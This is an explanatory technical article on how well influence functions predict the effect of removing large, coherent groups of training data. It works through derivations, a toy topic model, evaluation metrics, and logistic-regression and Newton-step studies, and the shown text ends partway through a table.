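# How accurately influence functions predict the removal of large groups of training data

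## How influence estimates predict the effect of removing training data

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would differ if some of its training examples had been missing. Deleting the examples and retraining would measure this directly, but retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and each new set of examples requires another run. An influence function instead uses the existing model to calculate the rate at which the model changes when the examples' weight in training is reduced very slightly. It then estimates the effect of removing the examples by assuming that the model keeps changing at this rate until their weight reaches zero.

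Jaeckel and Hampel developed the method in robust statistics in the early 1970s. Koh and Liang brought it into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it repeatedly, leaving out a different one of the 500 most influential images each time. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely.

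Many practical questions, however, are about groups. A developer may want to know how a language model would behave without any text on a certain topic, or how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from one data supplier. Removing a group can be a large change, and a derivative only describes small ones. The concern is greatest for a coherent group, whose examples resemble one another. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that removing any one example from a cluster may barely change the model, while removing all of them changes it a lot.

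Whether the straight-line estimate is accurate enough for a large group of training data depends on its use. It can be used to rank groups by importance, to predict the size of each group's effect, or to recover the parameters that retraining would have produced. An estimate can succeed at one of these and fail badly at another, so the evidence for each needs separate treatment.

### From retraining to a formula

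Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training finds the θ that minimizes a total loss L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ, where ℓᵢ measures how badly the model does on example i. Many training procedures also add to L a penalty on large parameters, which remains when examples are removed.

Now take a set S of examples, and let θ₋ₛ be the parameters that training would find without them. The removal fraction is the share of the training set that S makes up. Most users care about some consequence of the parameters, such as the loss on a test example, and this quantity is the target function f. The actual effect of removing S is then

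f(θ₋ₛ) − f(θ)

If S holds only one example, this is that example's leave-one-out effect.

To estimate the effect without retraining, imagine turning the weight of the examples in S down gradually. Let t run from 0, where they count fully, to 1, where they count for nothing, and let θ(t) be the parameters that minimize L minus t times the summed loss on S. This path starts at θ(0) = θ and ends at θ(1) = θ₋ₛ. Every point on it is a minimum, so the gradient there is zero:

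∇L(θ(t)) − t Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ(t)) = 0

Here and below, Σ runs over the examples in S. Differentiating this equation with respect to t gives the rate θ′(t) at which the parameters move:

[∇²L(θ(t)) − t Σ ∇²ℓᵢ(θ(t))] θ′(t) = Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ(t))

At t = 0 the second term in the brackets drops out, and the rest depends only on the model already trained. The initial rate is then θ′(0) = H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss at θ and H is the Hessian of L at θ. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

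Getting from this rate to an estimate takes two straight-line approximations. One treats the parameters as a linear function of the data weights. The true path may bend, but the estimate keeps to its initial slope all the way from t = 0 to t = 1:

θ₋ₛ ≈ θ + H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

The other treats the target as a linear function of the parameters, so that a shift in θ changes f by the gradient of f times the shift:

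f(θ₋ₛ) − f(θ) ≈ ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

The right-hand side is the first-order influence estimate. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) states the parameter formula in this summed form. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) derives both approximations for an average loss instead. Averaging puts a factor of 1/n in front of the formula but also divides H by n, so the answer is the same. Koh and Liang's version has a minus sign because they describe adding weight to an example rather than removing it.

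The derivation assumes that the loss is twice continuously differentiable, the Hessian is invertible, and the parameters are at a minimum. Regularized logistic regression meets these conditions, but neural networks generally do not. For neural networks, the estimate tracks a somewhat different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which a later section explains.

### Why the estimate adds up

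The formula depends on the set S only through a sum of gradients, so the estimates are additive, meaning that the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members.

For a given target, Koh and Liang compute the vector H⁻¹∇f(θ) once and multiply it by each example's gradient to get that example's score. Estimating the effect of removing any group then only requires adding its members' scores. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, list this additivity among the properties that users want, partly because it simplifies searching. To find the 100 examples whose joint removal has the largest predicted effect, one sorts the scores and takes the top 100. Doing the same by retraining would require a run for every possible group of 100. However, if the target is the loss on the removed examples themselves, it changes with the group, and Koh and colleagues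 note that each group then needs its own calculation.

Heo and colleagues stress that additivity comes from the first-order approximation, not from the actual effect of retraining. When two examples provide the same information, removing either one can have little effect on the model's performance, while removing both can do much more harm. Adding their influence scores misses this because each score is computed with the other example still in the training set.

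### A topic that rests on one weight

A very small model shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a single weight θ represents a topic. In the training data, 99 examples are about the topic, each with feature 1 and label 1, so the loss on each is ½(θ − 1)². The penalty is ½θ², and no other data affect the weight.

Training minimizes 99 · ½(θ − 1)² + ½θ². Setting the derivative 99(θ − 1) + θ to zero gives θ = 0.99. The second derivative is H = 99 + 1 = 100, and each topic example has gradient g = θ − 1 = −0.01.

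Removing one example and retraining gives θ = 98/99, a change of −0.000101. The first-order estimate is g/H = −0.01/100 = −0.000100, which is off by only 1%. Removing all 99 examples leaves only the penalty, so retraining gives θ = 0, a change of −0.99. The estimate for removing all 99 is 99 times the single-example estimate, or −0.0099. It predicts a weight of about 0.98, with the topic almost intact, whereas retraining would erase the topic.

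The error builds up slowly and then very fast:

| Topic examples removed | Actual change in θ | First-order estimate | Actual ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.000101 | −0.000100 | 1.01 |
| 10 | −0.00111 | −0.00100 | 1.11 |
| 50 | −0.0100 | −0.0050 | 2 |
| 90 | −0.0900 | −0.0090 | 10 |
| 98 | −0.4900 | −0.0098 | 50 |
| 99 | −0.9900 | −0.0099 | 100 |

When k examples are removed, the actual change is 100/(100 − k) times the estimate, because the estimate divides by the curvature of the full training loss, 100, although only 100 − k remains after the removal. (A Newton step, covered in a later section, divides by the remaining curvature.) The path θ(t) also shows why the estimate is too small. When all 99 examples have lost half their weight, θ has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.98, and when they have lost 99% of their weight, it is still about 0.50. About half of the fall happens as the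 last 1% of the weight is removed, but the estimate uses the slope at the start of the path, where the examples have their full weight.

Adding up exact leave-one-out effects is hardly more accurate than using the first-order estimate. In the topic model, the 99 leave-one-out effects sum to −0.01, almost as far from the actual group effect of −0.99 as the first-order estimate. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a general result for linear regression. Let h be an example's leverage, the fraction of the curvature in its own direction that comes from the example itself. If the data contain c identical copies of the example, removing all of them has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. In the topic model, h is 1/100 and c is 99, so the ratio is 9,801, whereas adding up the individual effects would give a ratio of 99. The ratio grows without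 limit as ch approaches 1, where the copies supply all the curvature in that direction.

So far the estimate has predicted the model's weight θ, and its only error has come from assuming that θ changes linearly with the data weights. Predicting the loss on a new text about the topic, again ½(θ − 1)², adds a second error because the estimate also assumes that the loss changes linearly with θ. Retraining without the topic raises this loss from 0.00005 to 0.5. The estimate multiplies the slope of the loss at θ = 0.99, which is −0.01, by the predicted shift of −0.0099, which gives a rise of 0.000099. That is about 5,050 times too small. The predicted shift in θ is 100 times too small, and the remaining factor of about 50 arises because the loss function is nearly flat at the trained weight and much steeper further away.

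None of these figures depends on the size of the rest of the training set, so the fraction of the data removed is not enough to predict how accurate the estimate will be. Suppose the training set has 9,900 examples and 99 of them carry the topic. Removing those 99 takes away only 1% of the data, but it may take away all the support for one direction in parameter space. If all 9,900 examples carried the topic, removing 99 of them would also take away 1% of the data, and the estimate would be right to within about 1%.

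### How researchers score an estimate

To test an estimate, researchers retrain without a number of different groups and compare predicted with actual effects. They can make this comparison in several ways, and the choice affects the verdict a great deal. Take five groups and two competing estimates of their effects on a test loss, all invented for illustration:

| Group | Actual effect | Shrunken estimate | Shuffled estimate |
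|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.80 |

Both estimates have the correct sign for every group, predicting that its removal raises the loss. The most common measure beyond the sign is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the groups and runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. The shrunken estimate scores 1, even though every number in it is ten times too small. The shuffled estimate scores 0.8 because it swaps two pairs of neighboring groups.

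R² reverses this ranking. It equals one minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the actual effects from their average. A perfect estimate scores 1, and predicting the average for every group scores 0. The shuffled estimate scores 0.87, while the shrunken one scores −1.97, far worse than predicting the average. Some authors use R² to mean the square of the Pearson correlation, which ignores scale and would give the shrunken estimate a 1. The simplest check on scale is the slope of predicted against actual effects, which is 0.1 for the shrunken estimate and would be 1 for an ideal one.

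Which measure matters depends on how the estimates are used. A correct ranking is enough to identify the data supplier with the most influence on a model, but judging whether deleting a source would push an error rate past some limit also requires an accurate estimate of the effect's size.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins) measures parameter error as the distance between the predicted parameter vector and the retrained one. This error can be large even when the prediction for a particular target is accurate, because many parameter settings can produce the same loss on one test example. In the topic model, the estimate puts the weight at 0.98 after a full deletion when the correct value is 0, yet it correctly predicts no change for any text that does not involve the topic. Using the estimate to edit a model so that it no longer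 reflects a forget set of unwanted examples requires accurate parameters, not just an accurate prediction for one target.

If the estimates are too small by the same factor for every group, the groups stay in order, but if the factor varies between groups, the order can change. Suppose the model has a second topic with its own weight, the same penalty and 49 examples, and we remove 30 of them. The estimated change in that weight is −0.012, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.0099 estimated for removing the whole first topic. The actual changes are −0.03 and −0.99, so the estimates rank the two removals in the wrong order. Koh and colleagues construct synthetic data on the same principle, removing copies of single points, and show that the correlation between predicted and actual effects can be low even in such a simple setting.

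### The linear datamodeling score

Most recent work on neural networks reports a rank measure called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023). To compute it, an evaluator draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training set, trains a model on each, and records the model's output on a test query. The method being evaluated scores every training example, and its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs across all subsets, averaged over many queries. *LoRIF* (2026), for instance, uses 100 subsets, each containing half of the training data. Two runs on the same data can differ because of random initialization and data order, so evaluators usually train several times per subset and average the outputs, as *Better Hessians Matter*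 (2025) describes. With five runs per subset, 100 subsets require training 500 models.

Even this many runs leave some noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that randomness in retraining pulls the score towards zero. The measured Pearson version of the score equals the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of runs per subset and λ is the variance from training randomness divided by the variance from the choice of subset. Vary and colleagues estimate a typical λ of 3.43 for a small image classifier (ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10), so a flawless method would score only 0.77 with five runs per subset and 0.48 with one. For the language model GPT-2 on a small text corpus, λ is 0.39, and noise lowers the five-run score by just 4%. A middling LDS may therefore partly reflect noise in the test, and scores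 from different models or numbers of runs are hard to compare directly. Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by estimating its variance, and can reproduce the usual five-run score with between a half and a fifth as many retrainings.

Hu and colleagues object that the LDS assumes a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects, so a method might score well because it fits that assumption and not because it attributes effects more accurately. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) offers some support for this objection. On the same retrained models, one nonlinear method's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the outcomes, but the LDS computed from its individual scores was 0.386. The paper also notes that any rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, so it cannot show whether their magnitudes are right.

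Using random subsets may be the more serious limitation for the removal of coherent groups. Suppose an evaluator computes the LDS for the topic model, with θ as the output and 9,900 training examples in all. A random half of the data will nearly always leave out between 35 and 65 of the 99 topic examples, and over that range the estimate is too small by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 3. The LDS is still 1, because the predicted and actual changes both grow steadily with the number of topic examples left out and so rank the subsets identically. The estimate is 100 times too small when the whole topic is removed, but the chance that a random half leaves out all 99 examples is less than one in 10²⁹.

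## Logistic regression tested on groups of up to a quarter of the data

A random half of the training data almost never leaves out a whole topic, so testing the first-order estimate on coherent groups requires choosing the groups deliberately. Earlier tests had mostly removed single examples. In 2019, Koh and colleagues retrained logistic regression models thousands of times, each time without a different group of up to 25% of the training examples. They designed the groups to make the estimate as inaccurate as possible.

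Logistic regression suits this kind of test because its regularized loss has only one minimum. Retraining reaches that minimum whatever the random seed, so a gap between the predicted and actual effect comes from the influence function's linear extrapolation, not from training noise.

### Datasets, groups and targets

The study covers six datasets. The total loss includes a penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² on large parameters, and Koh and colleagues chose its strength λ by cross-validation. The table gives λ divided by the number of training examples.

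| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | λ/n | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 | 0.00022 | 68.2% |
| Enron | Detect spam | 4,137 | 3,289 | 0.001 | 96.1% |
| Dogfish | Tell images of dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 0.022 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Recognize handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 0.001 | 92.1% |
| CDR | Decide whether a text says that a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 0.0001 | 67.4% |
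| MultiNLI | Decide whether two sentences agree, conflict or neither | 392,702 | 600 | 0.0001 | 50.4% |

MultiNLI was too large for thousands of retrainings, so the constructed groups come from the other five datasets. Koh and colleagues formed them in seven ways:

- examples with similar values of one randomly chosen feature
- examples from one cluster, with the clustering based on features
- examples from one cluster, with the clustering based on loss gradients
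- random examples from a single class
- random examples from the whole training set
- examples with a large positive estimated influence on the loss of one test example
- examples with a large negative estimated influence on that loss

Each of the first five methods produced 100 groups, with sizes spread evenly from 0.25% to 25% of the data. For the two influence-based methods, Koh and colleagues picked six test examples, three at random and the three with the highest loss, and used each method to form 100 groups per test example. This makes 1,700 groups per dataset, except for MNIST, which has slightly fewer because each of its ten classes holds only about 10% of the data, too little for the larger single-class groups.

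The clustered groups are coherent, but few are complete clusters. To form a group of a given size, Koh and colleagues picked a cluster with at least that many members and drew the group from it at random, so some of the cluster usually stayed in the training set.

The experiments compared predicted and actual effects for three target functions. The test prediction is the model's linear output θᵀx on a test example, before its conversion into a probability. The test loss is the loss on that example. The self-loss is the total loss on the removed examples, and its change shows how much worse the model does on them without training on them. A ten-class model such as the one for MNIST has no single linear output, so it has no test prediction, which leaves 14 combinations of dataset and target.

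### Accurate order, inaccurate size

The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in all 14 combinations. These figures are for the test example with the highest loss, but the pattern was similar for more typical test examples. Groups with larger predicted effects thus generally had larger actual effects, even when they made up a quarter of the data.

The estimates were much less accurate about the sizes of the effects. They usually had the right sign but were too small, sometimes by a wide margin. Koh and colleagues trace this observation back to work by Pregibon in 1981.

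For test loss, the estimate was reliably too small only for groups whose removal raised the loss. The loss is a convex function of the model's output, so the tangent line at the current output lies below the true curve. This makes predicted rises too small and predicted falls too large.

Suppose a test example has a margin of −2. The margin is the model's output multiplied by the correct label (1 or −1), so a negative margin means a wrong answer. The logistic loss at this margin is about 2.13, and its slope is −0.88. Suppose also that the estimated change in the margin is exactly right. If removing a group lowers the margin by 4, a linear estimate using this slope gives a rise in loss of 3.52, while the actual rise is 3.88. If the removal raises the margin by 4, the linear estimate is a fall of 3.52, which would take the loss below zero, while the actual fall is 2.00.

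Koh and colleagues reduced this error by calculating the test loss directly from the estimated parameters instead of using a linear approximation. This takes more computation for each group and did little to reduce the error for self-loss. The correlation also generally rose with the penalty strength λ when they repeated the experiment on four of the datasets, with MNIST cut to a tenth of its size.

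The correlations for test prediction and test loss are not separate pieces of evidence. For a binary classifier and a given test example, the loss is a monotonic function of the linear output, so ranking groups by their effect on one is equivalent to ranking them by their effect on the other. Group size alone probably also explains part of the high correlations. The groups differ in size by a factor of up to 100, and larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects, especially on self-loss, which can only rise when the group is removed from the training set. The LDS avoids this problem because its subsets are all the same size.

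### Labeling functions and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues also tested two kinds of naturally occurring groups. The labels in the CDR dataset come from 28 labeling functions, small programs that each read a text and either label it or abstain. Removing a function means removing the examples it labeled. Across the functions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on the total test loss was 1.

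This was a fairly easy ranking task. Each labeling function outputs only positive or only negative labels, so removing one shifts the balance between the classes. A function's influence was closely tied to the number of texts it labeled, while its accuracy made no visible difference. Removing a function also left much of the text it had labeled in the training set, because a text labeled by several functions appeared once for each, with the weight divided equally among the copies, and only one copy was removed.

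In MultiNLI, 380 crowdworkers wrote the example sentences, and each group consisted of one worker's examples. The correlation between estimated and actual effects on the test loss ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genres of text in the test set. Here the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. The most prolific worker wrote about 35,000 examples, 9% of the training set, and retraining without those examples confirmed the direction of the estimated effect.

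The correlations may be lower because workers who improved the model on some genres tended to make it worse on others. A worker's effect on the total test loss is then a small difference between larger opposing effects, and moderate errors in estimating those effects can change the order of the workers. Unusually large groups did not cause the lower correlations, since an average worker wrote about 1,030 examples, or 0.26% of the data, close to the smallest of the constructed groups.

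### Splitting the error in two

To explain these results, Koh and colleagues compare the first-order estimate with a Newton step. Both start from the trained parameters θ and the summed gradient of the removed examples, Σgᵢ. The first-order estimate multiplies this sum by the inverse of the full Hessian H, which here includes the curvature of the penalty. The Newton step first subtracts the removed examples' own curvature, Hₛ, and shifts the parameters by

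(H − Hₛ)⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

This is the exact answer if the loss on the remaining data is quadratic. Otherwise it is the minimum of the quadratic function that best fits that loss near θ. The error of the first-order estimate then has two parts:

actual effect − estimate = (actual effect − Newton prediction) + (Newton prediction − estimate)

Proposition 1 in the paper bounds the gap between the actual effect and the Newton prediction. The gap arises only because curvature changes as the parameters move, so it is zero for a quadratic loss. The bound grows with the square of the number of removed examples and with the rate at which the curvature can change. It is inversely proportional to the cube of σₘᵢₙ + λ, where σₘᵢₙ is the curvature of the training loss in its flattest direction.

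This bound is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee for the datasets in the study. If σₘᵢₙ is negligible, the bound is proportional to the square of the removal fraction divided by the cube of λ/n. For Enron, with a quarter of the data removed, that is 0.25²/0.001³, or about 60 million, times constants that depend on the data and the target. Rubinstein and Hopkins show that such bounds need not shrink as the training set grows under the small penalties that work best in practice, and they prove much tighter bounds for logistic regression with Gaussian features. In the experiments, the Newton step was very accurate on most datasets, with somewhat larger errors on Diabetes. Most of the first-order estimate's error must therefore come from its difference from the Newton step.

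Proposition 2 gives an expression for this second gap. One term comes from the curvature that disappears with the removed examples. The others come from the curvature of the target function and vanish if the target is linear, as the test prediction is. Let σₘₐₓ be the largest curvature of the training data in any direction. After a change of coordinates based on the Hessian, the Newton step stretches the estimated parameter shift by a factor between 1 and 1 + σₘₐₓ/λ. This factor can differ between directions, which matters a great deal for ranking.

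Proposition 3 applies this to self-loss. Apart from a remainder that depends on third derivatives, the Newton prediction is at least as large as the first-order estimate, and at most

1 + 3σₘₐₓ/(2λ) + σₘₐₓ²/(2λ²)

times as large. This explains why the estimate is too small for self-loss. On a graph of predicted against actual effects, it confines the groups to a cone between two lines.

The cone can be extremely wide. In the topic model from the previous section, where 99 examples support a single weight, σₘₐₓ is 99 and λ is 1, so the upper limit is 1 + 148.5 + 4,900.5 = 5,050. Removing the whole topic reaches this limit exactly, since the self-loss rises by about 49.5 while the estimate is about 0.0098. On the real datasets, λ was also small compared with σₘₐₓ, and large errors were possible under the theory. Yet the groups lay along a narrow curve inside the cone, which the propositions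 do not explain.

### The multiplier for repeated examples

Koh and colleagues find a similar guarantee for the test prediction only when the removed group consists of k identical copies of one example. The result shows for which removals the estimate is least accurate.

Let the example have features x and label y, which is 1 or −1, and let its loss be φ(yθᵀx) for some function φ. Its gradient is yφ′x, and its Hessian is φ″xxᵀ, because y² = 1. Removing k copies leaves a curvature of H − kφ″xxᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by H⁻¹x gives

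(H − kφ″xxᵀ) H⁻¹x = x − kφ″x (xᵀH⁻¹x) = (1 − kφ″xᵀH⁻¹x) x

The last step works because xᵀH⁻¹x is a single number. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of H − kφ″xxᵀ and dividing by the bracket on the right gives

(H − kφ″xxᵀ)⁻¹ x = H⁻¹x / (1 − kφ″xᵀH⁻¹x)

The summed gradient of the group is kyφ′x, which is just a multiple of x. Multiplying both sides by kyφ′ therefore turns the left side into the Newton step and the numerator on the right into the first-order estimate. The Newton step equals the estimate times

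1 / (1 − kφ″xᵀH⁻¹x)

In the topic model, x and φ″ are both 1, H is 100 and k is 99, so the multiplier is 1/(1 − 99/100) = 100. Its loss is quadratic, so the Newton step matches retraining, and the estimate for removing the topic is 100 times too small.

The quantity φ″xᵀH⁻¹x is the example's leverage h, so the multiplier is 1/(1 − kh). The removed copies supply a fraction kh of the curvature in the direction of x, and 1 − kh remains.

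The multiplier therefore depends on how much similar data remains. When no similar examples remain, only the penalty constrains the parameters in the direction of x, and the multiplier can reach its upper limit of 1 + σₘₐₓ/λ. Adding copies has the opposite effect, because they increase the curvature. The multiplier becomes 1/(1 + kh) and the estimate is too large. Koh and colleagues also point out this reversal.

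For logistic regression, the multiplier relates the estimate to the Newton step, which only approximates retraining. This is because φ″ equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct label, and so changes as the parameters move, but the multiplier uses its value before the removal.

### Two counterexamples

Koh and colleagues then construct two synthetic datasets on which the estimate fails. Both compare it with the Newton step instead of retraining.

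In one dataset, the influence estimate and the Newton step can have opposite signs. The dataset has 120 points in 60 dimensions, drawn from two overlapping clouds, one for each class. Koh and colleagues calculated the parameter shift that each method predicts for removing each possible pair of points, and kept the 120 pairs whose two shifts differed most in direction. They then searched for a test point on which the two sets of predictions would be as weakly related as possible. Such a point can exist because, when two shifts are not parallel, a test point can be chosen to give almost any combination of predictions.

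A smaller example with a squared loss, for which the Newton step is the same as retraining, shows how this happens. The total curvature is 10 in each of two parameter directions, and we remove two examples, each with a gradient of 1 in its own direction. The first supplies 9 of the 10 units of curvature in its direction, and the second supplies 1. The influence estimate divides both gradients by 10 and predicts a shift of (0.1, 0.1). Retraining divides them by the remaining curvature, 1 and 9, and gives a shift of (1, 0.11). On a test point with features (1, −2), the estimate predicts that the output will fall by 0.1, but it rises by 0.78.

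In the other counterexample, the estimates have the correct signs but put the groups in the wrong order. The dataset consists of many copies of four points in two dimensions, with two oppositely labeled points on each axis. Every group consists of copies of one point. Because the axes are at right angles, removing copies on one axis does not change the curvature along the other. Koh and colleagues could therefore place the points at distances from the origin that make the multiplier large on one axis and small on the other. On a graph of the estimate against the Newton step, the groups form two separate lines, and a group with a small estimate can have a larger effect than one with a large estimate.

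The sign reversal required choosing both the pairs and the test point deliberately. The incorrect ranking is more worrying in practice because it only requires two groups whose removal leaves different amounts of similar data in the training set.

### Why good ranking is not guaranteed

The correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 are an empirical finding that the theory does not imply. Koh and colleagues do not explain them, but their multiplier and their way of forming groups suggest part of an explanation. Two groups swap places in the ranking only if their multipliers differ by a larger factor than their estimated effects do. The estimated effects varied widely in these experiments because the groups varied so much in size. The multipliers probably varied less, because most groups left similar examples in the training set. This would not be true of a group containing every text on a topic.

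In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) give a more general explanation of why the effect of removing a group is often close to the sum of its members' individual effects. They treat a model's output as a function of which examples are in a random training set, and separate the contributions of single examples from those of interactions between examples. They prove that interactions matter little if the output is stable, meaning that models trained on partly overlapping random subsets give similar outputs. In their experiments with neural networks, about 44% of 1,000 test examples scored above 0.9 on a stability scale with a maximum of 1. However, their proof covers an average over random subsets, not the removal of a chosen group. They also describe simple settings in which adding up individual effects is wrong by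 a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group.

The ranking can also fail on ordinary data. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, generated 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and added a cluster of ten points far to the right. A least-squares line had a slope of 0.52 with all the data and −0.99 without the ten points. They then used the first-order estimate to search for the 1% of the data whose removal would lower the slope most. The estimate ranked a mixture of clustered and ordinary points above the ten-point cluster, but removing that mixture left the slope positive.

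The multiplier accounts for this failure. Based on the averages of the distributions that Huang and colleagues used, the ten clustered points supply about 96% of the curvature in their direction, so the multiplier is about 25. The estimated fall in the slope from removing all ten is about 0.06, while the actual fall is 1.51. This search is a harsher test than the one in Koh and colleagues' study because it covers every possible group of ten rather than groups chosen in advance. But the cluster makes up 1% of the data, and nobody designed it to make the estimate fail.

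Influence functions can rank even single examples in the wrong order. In linear regression, the actual effect of removing one example is the estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. This is the same multiplier with k = 1. Hu and colleagues prove that an example with high leverage can therefore have the largest actual effect while another example has the largest estimate.

### What fixed features leave untested

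All of these models are convex and use features that training does not change. The MultiNLI model represents each sentence as an average of word vectors learned elsewhere, so removing a worker's examples cannot change these representations. Its accuracy was only 50.4% on a task with three possible answers. For CDR, Koh and colleagues used the training data to select the 328 features but kept them fixed for every removal. Repeating the whole procedure without the removed data might produce different features and a different actual effect.

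The experiments also compare predictions and losses, not parameters, so they do not show whether the estimate could replace retraining as a way to produce an edited model. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) still uses the Dogfish classifier as a test case, alongside neural networks. Removing a group from a neural network's training data can change the features it learns, and the loss may have many minima, so retraining can lead to a different one. Koh and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their findings apply to such models.

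## Newton steps and rescaled estimates in linear models

The first-order estimate fails on coherent groups because it divides by the curvature of the full training loss, some of which disappears with the group. A Newton step divides by the curvature that remains. In the 2019 experiments on logistic regression it nearly matched retraining, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many groups to test. Several researchers have therefore proposed a faster version that corrects each example's score separately. This version is much more accurate than the first-order estimate for many groups, but it fails when the removed examples supply most of the curvature in a shared direction, which can happen when a whole topic is removed.

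### One step on the remaining loss

Newton's method minimizes a function by fitting a quadratic to it at the current point, moving to the minimum of that quadratic, and repeating. To estimate the effect of removing a set S, one takes a single Newton step on the loss of the remaining data, starting from the trained parameters θ.

The gradient of the full loss is zero at θ, so the gradient of the remaining loss there is −Σ gᵢ. If the remaining loss is quadratic, its Hessian is H − Hₛ everywhere, where Hₛ is the removed examples' curvature, and its gradient at any other point θ′ is exactly

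−Σ gᵢ + (H − Hₛ)(θ′ − θ)

This is zero when θ′ − θ is the Newton step, (H − Hₛ)⁻¹ Σ gᵢ. With a squared loss and a quadratic penalty, θ′ is therefore exactly the retrained parameter vector, no matter how many examples S contains or how similar they are.

With other losses, the curvature changes between θ and θ′. Suppose the 99 examples in the topic model had a logistic loss instead of a squared one, with the same penalty of ½θ². Training would give a weight of 3.35, and retraining without 98 of the examples would lower it to 0.40. The Newton step would predict a weight of 0.14, overestimating the change by 9%. The first-order estimate would predict 2.57, which is only about a quarter of the actual change from 3.35.

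Inverting a matrix is the most computationally demanding part of a Newton step. The first-order estimate uses the same inverse, H⁻¹, for every group, but the Newton step needs the inverse of H − Hₛ, which differs for each group. Rubinstein and Hopkins give this as the reason people rarely use the Newton step at scale. Inverting a matrix with d rows takes on the order of d³ operations, or about nine billion for a classifier with 2,048 features. The Newton step is also not additive, so sorting examples by their individual scores no longer finds the group with the largest predicted effect.

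Linear models offer a shortcut for small groups, because each example adds curvature in only one direction. Hu and colleagues use it to write down the exact effect of a removal in linear regression. Let the matrix X hold the features of the k removed examples, one per row, and let r hold the model's errors on them (prediction minus label). Then

θ₋ₛ − θ = H⁻¹Xᵀ(I − M)⁻¹ r, where M = XH⁻¹Xᵀ

The matrix I − M has only k rows, so inverting it takes little compute if the group is small. The diagonal entries of M are the leverages of the removed examples. Each off-diagonal entry is the cross-leverage of two removed examples, which measures how far they constrain the same direction in parameter space. Replacing (I − M)⁻¹ with the identity matrix gives the first-order estimate, which ignores both leverage and cross-leverage.

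### Rescaling each example

The rescaled influence function accounts for leverage but not for overlap. Rubinstein and Hopkins compute a separate Newton step for each example, as if they were removing only that one, and add up the steps:

θ₋ₛ ≈ θ + Σ (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹ gᵢ

In a linear model, each term is the example's first-order estimate, H⁻¹gᵢ, multiplied by 1/(1 − hᵢ). The leverage hᵢ is the fraction of the curvature in the example's direction that comes from the example itself. The factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) is the 2019 multiplier for repeated examples, applied to a single copy.

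Without a penalty, the leverages of all n examples add up to the number of parameters d, so their average is d/n. The typical correction is about 1% when there are 100 examples per parameter, but a factor of about two when there are only two.

The correction adds very little computation. One copy of H⁻¹ is enough to compute all the leverages, and the rescaled scores are still additive, so users can still search for influential groups by sorting. Huang and colleagues timed both searches on 75,000 simulated data points with 50 features. The first-order search took 0.03 seconds, and the search using exact leave-one-out effects, which equal the rescaled scores in linear regression, took 0.05 seconds.

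Other researchers arrived at the same correction. Kuschnig and colleagues summed exact leave-one-out effects for linear regression in 2021, and Huang and colleagues extended the sum to other losses with Newton steps. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) derives the single-example step for models with many parameters. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) applies this step to leaderboards computed from pairwise matches. The correction multiplies the first-order estimate by 1/(1 − h) when a match is dropped and by 1/(1 + h) when one is added. Reversing a result leaves the curvature unchanged, so the estimate needs no correction.

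Rescaling works best when a single unusual example has a large effect on the fit. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and added one point at x = y = 1,000,000, which alone raised the fitted slope to 1. The first-order search selected an ordinary point instead of this outlier and predicted a slope of 0.999. The search with exact leave-one-out effects found the outlier and correctly predicted a slope of −1. In a regression on measurements of about 130 sparrows, removing one bird changed a coefficient from −0.69 to 0.40. The first-order estimate was −0.40, which has the wrong sign, while the rescaled estimate was exact.

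### Tests with up to 5% of the data removed

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the first-order estimate, the rescaled estimate and the Newton step with actual retraining. They trained logistic regression classifiers on six datasets, mostly using features from neural networks that they did not train further.

| Dataset | Task | Parameters (d) | Examples (n) | d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
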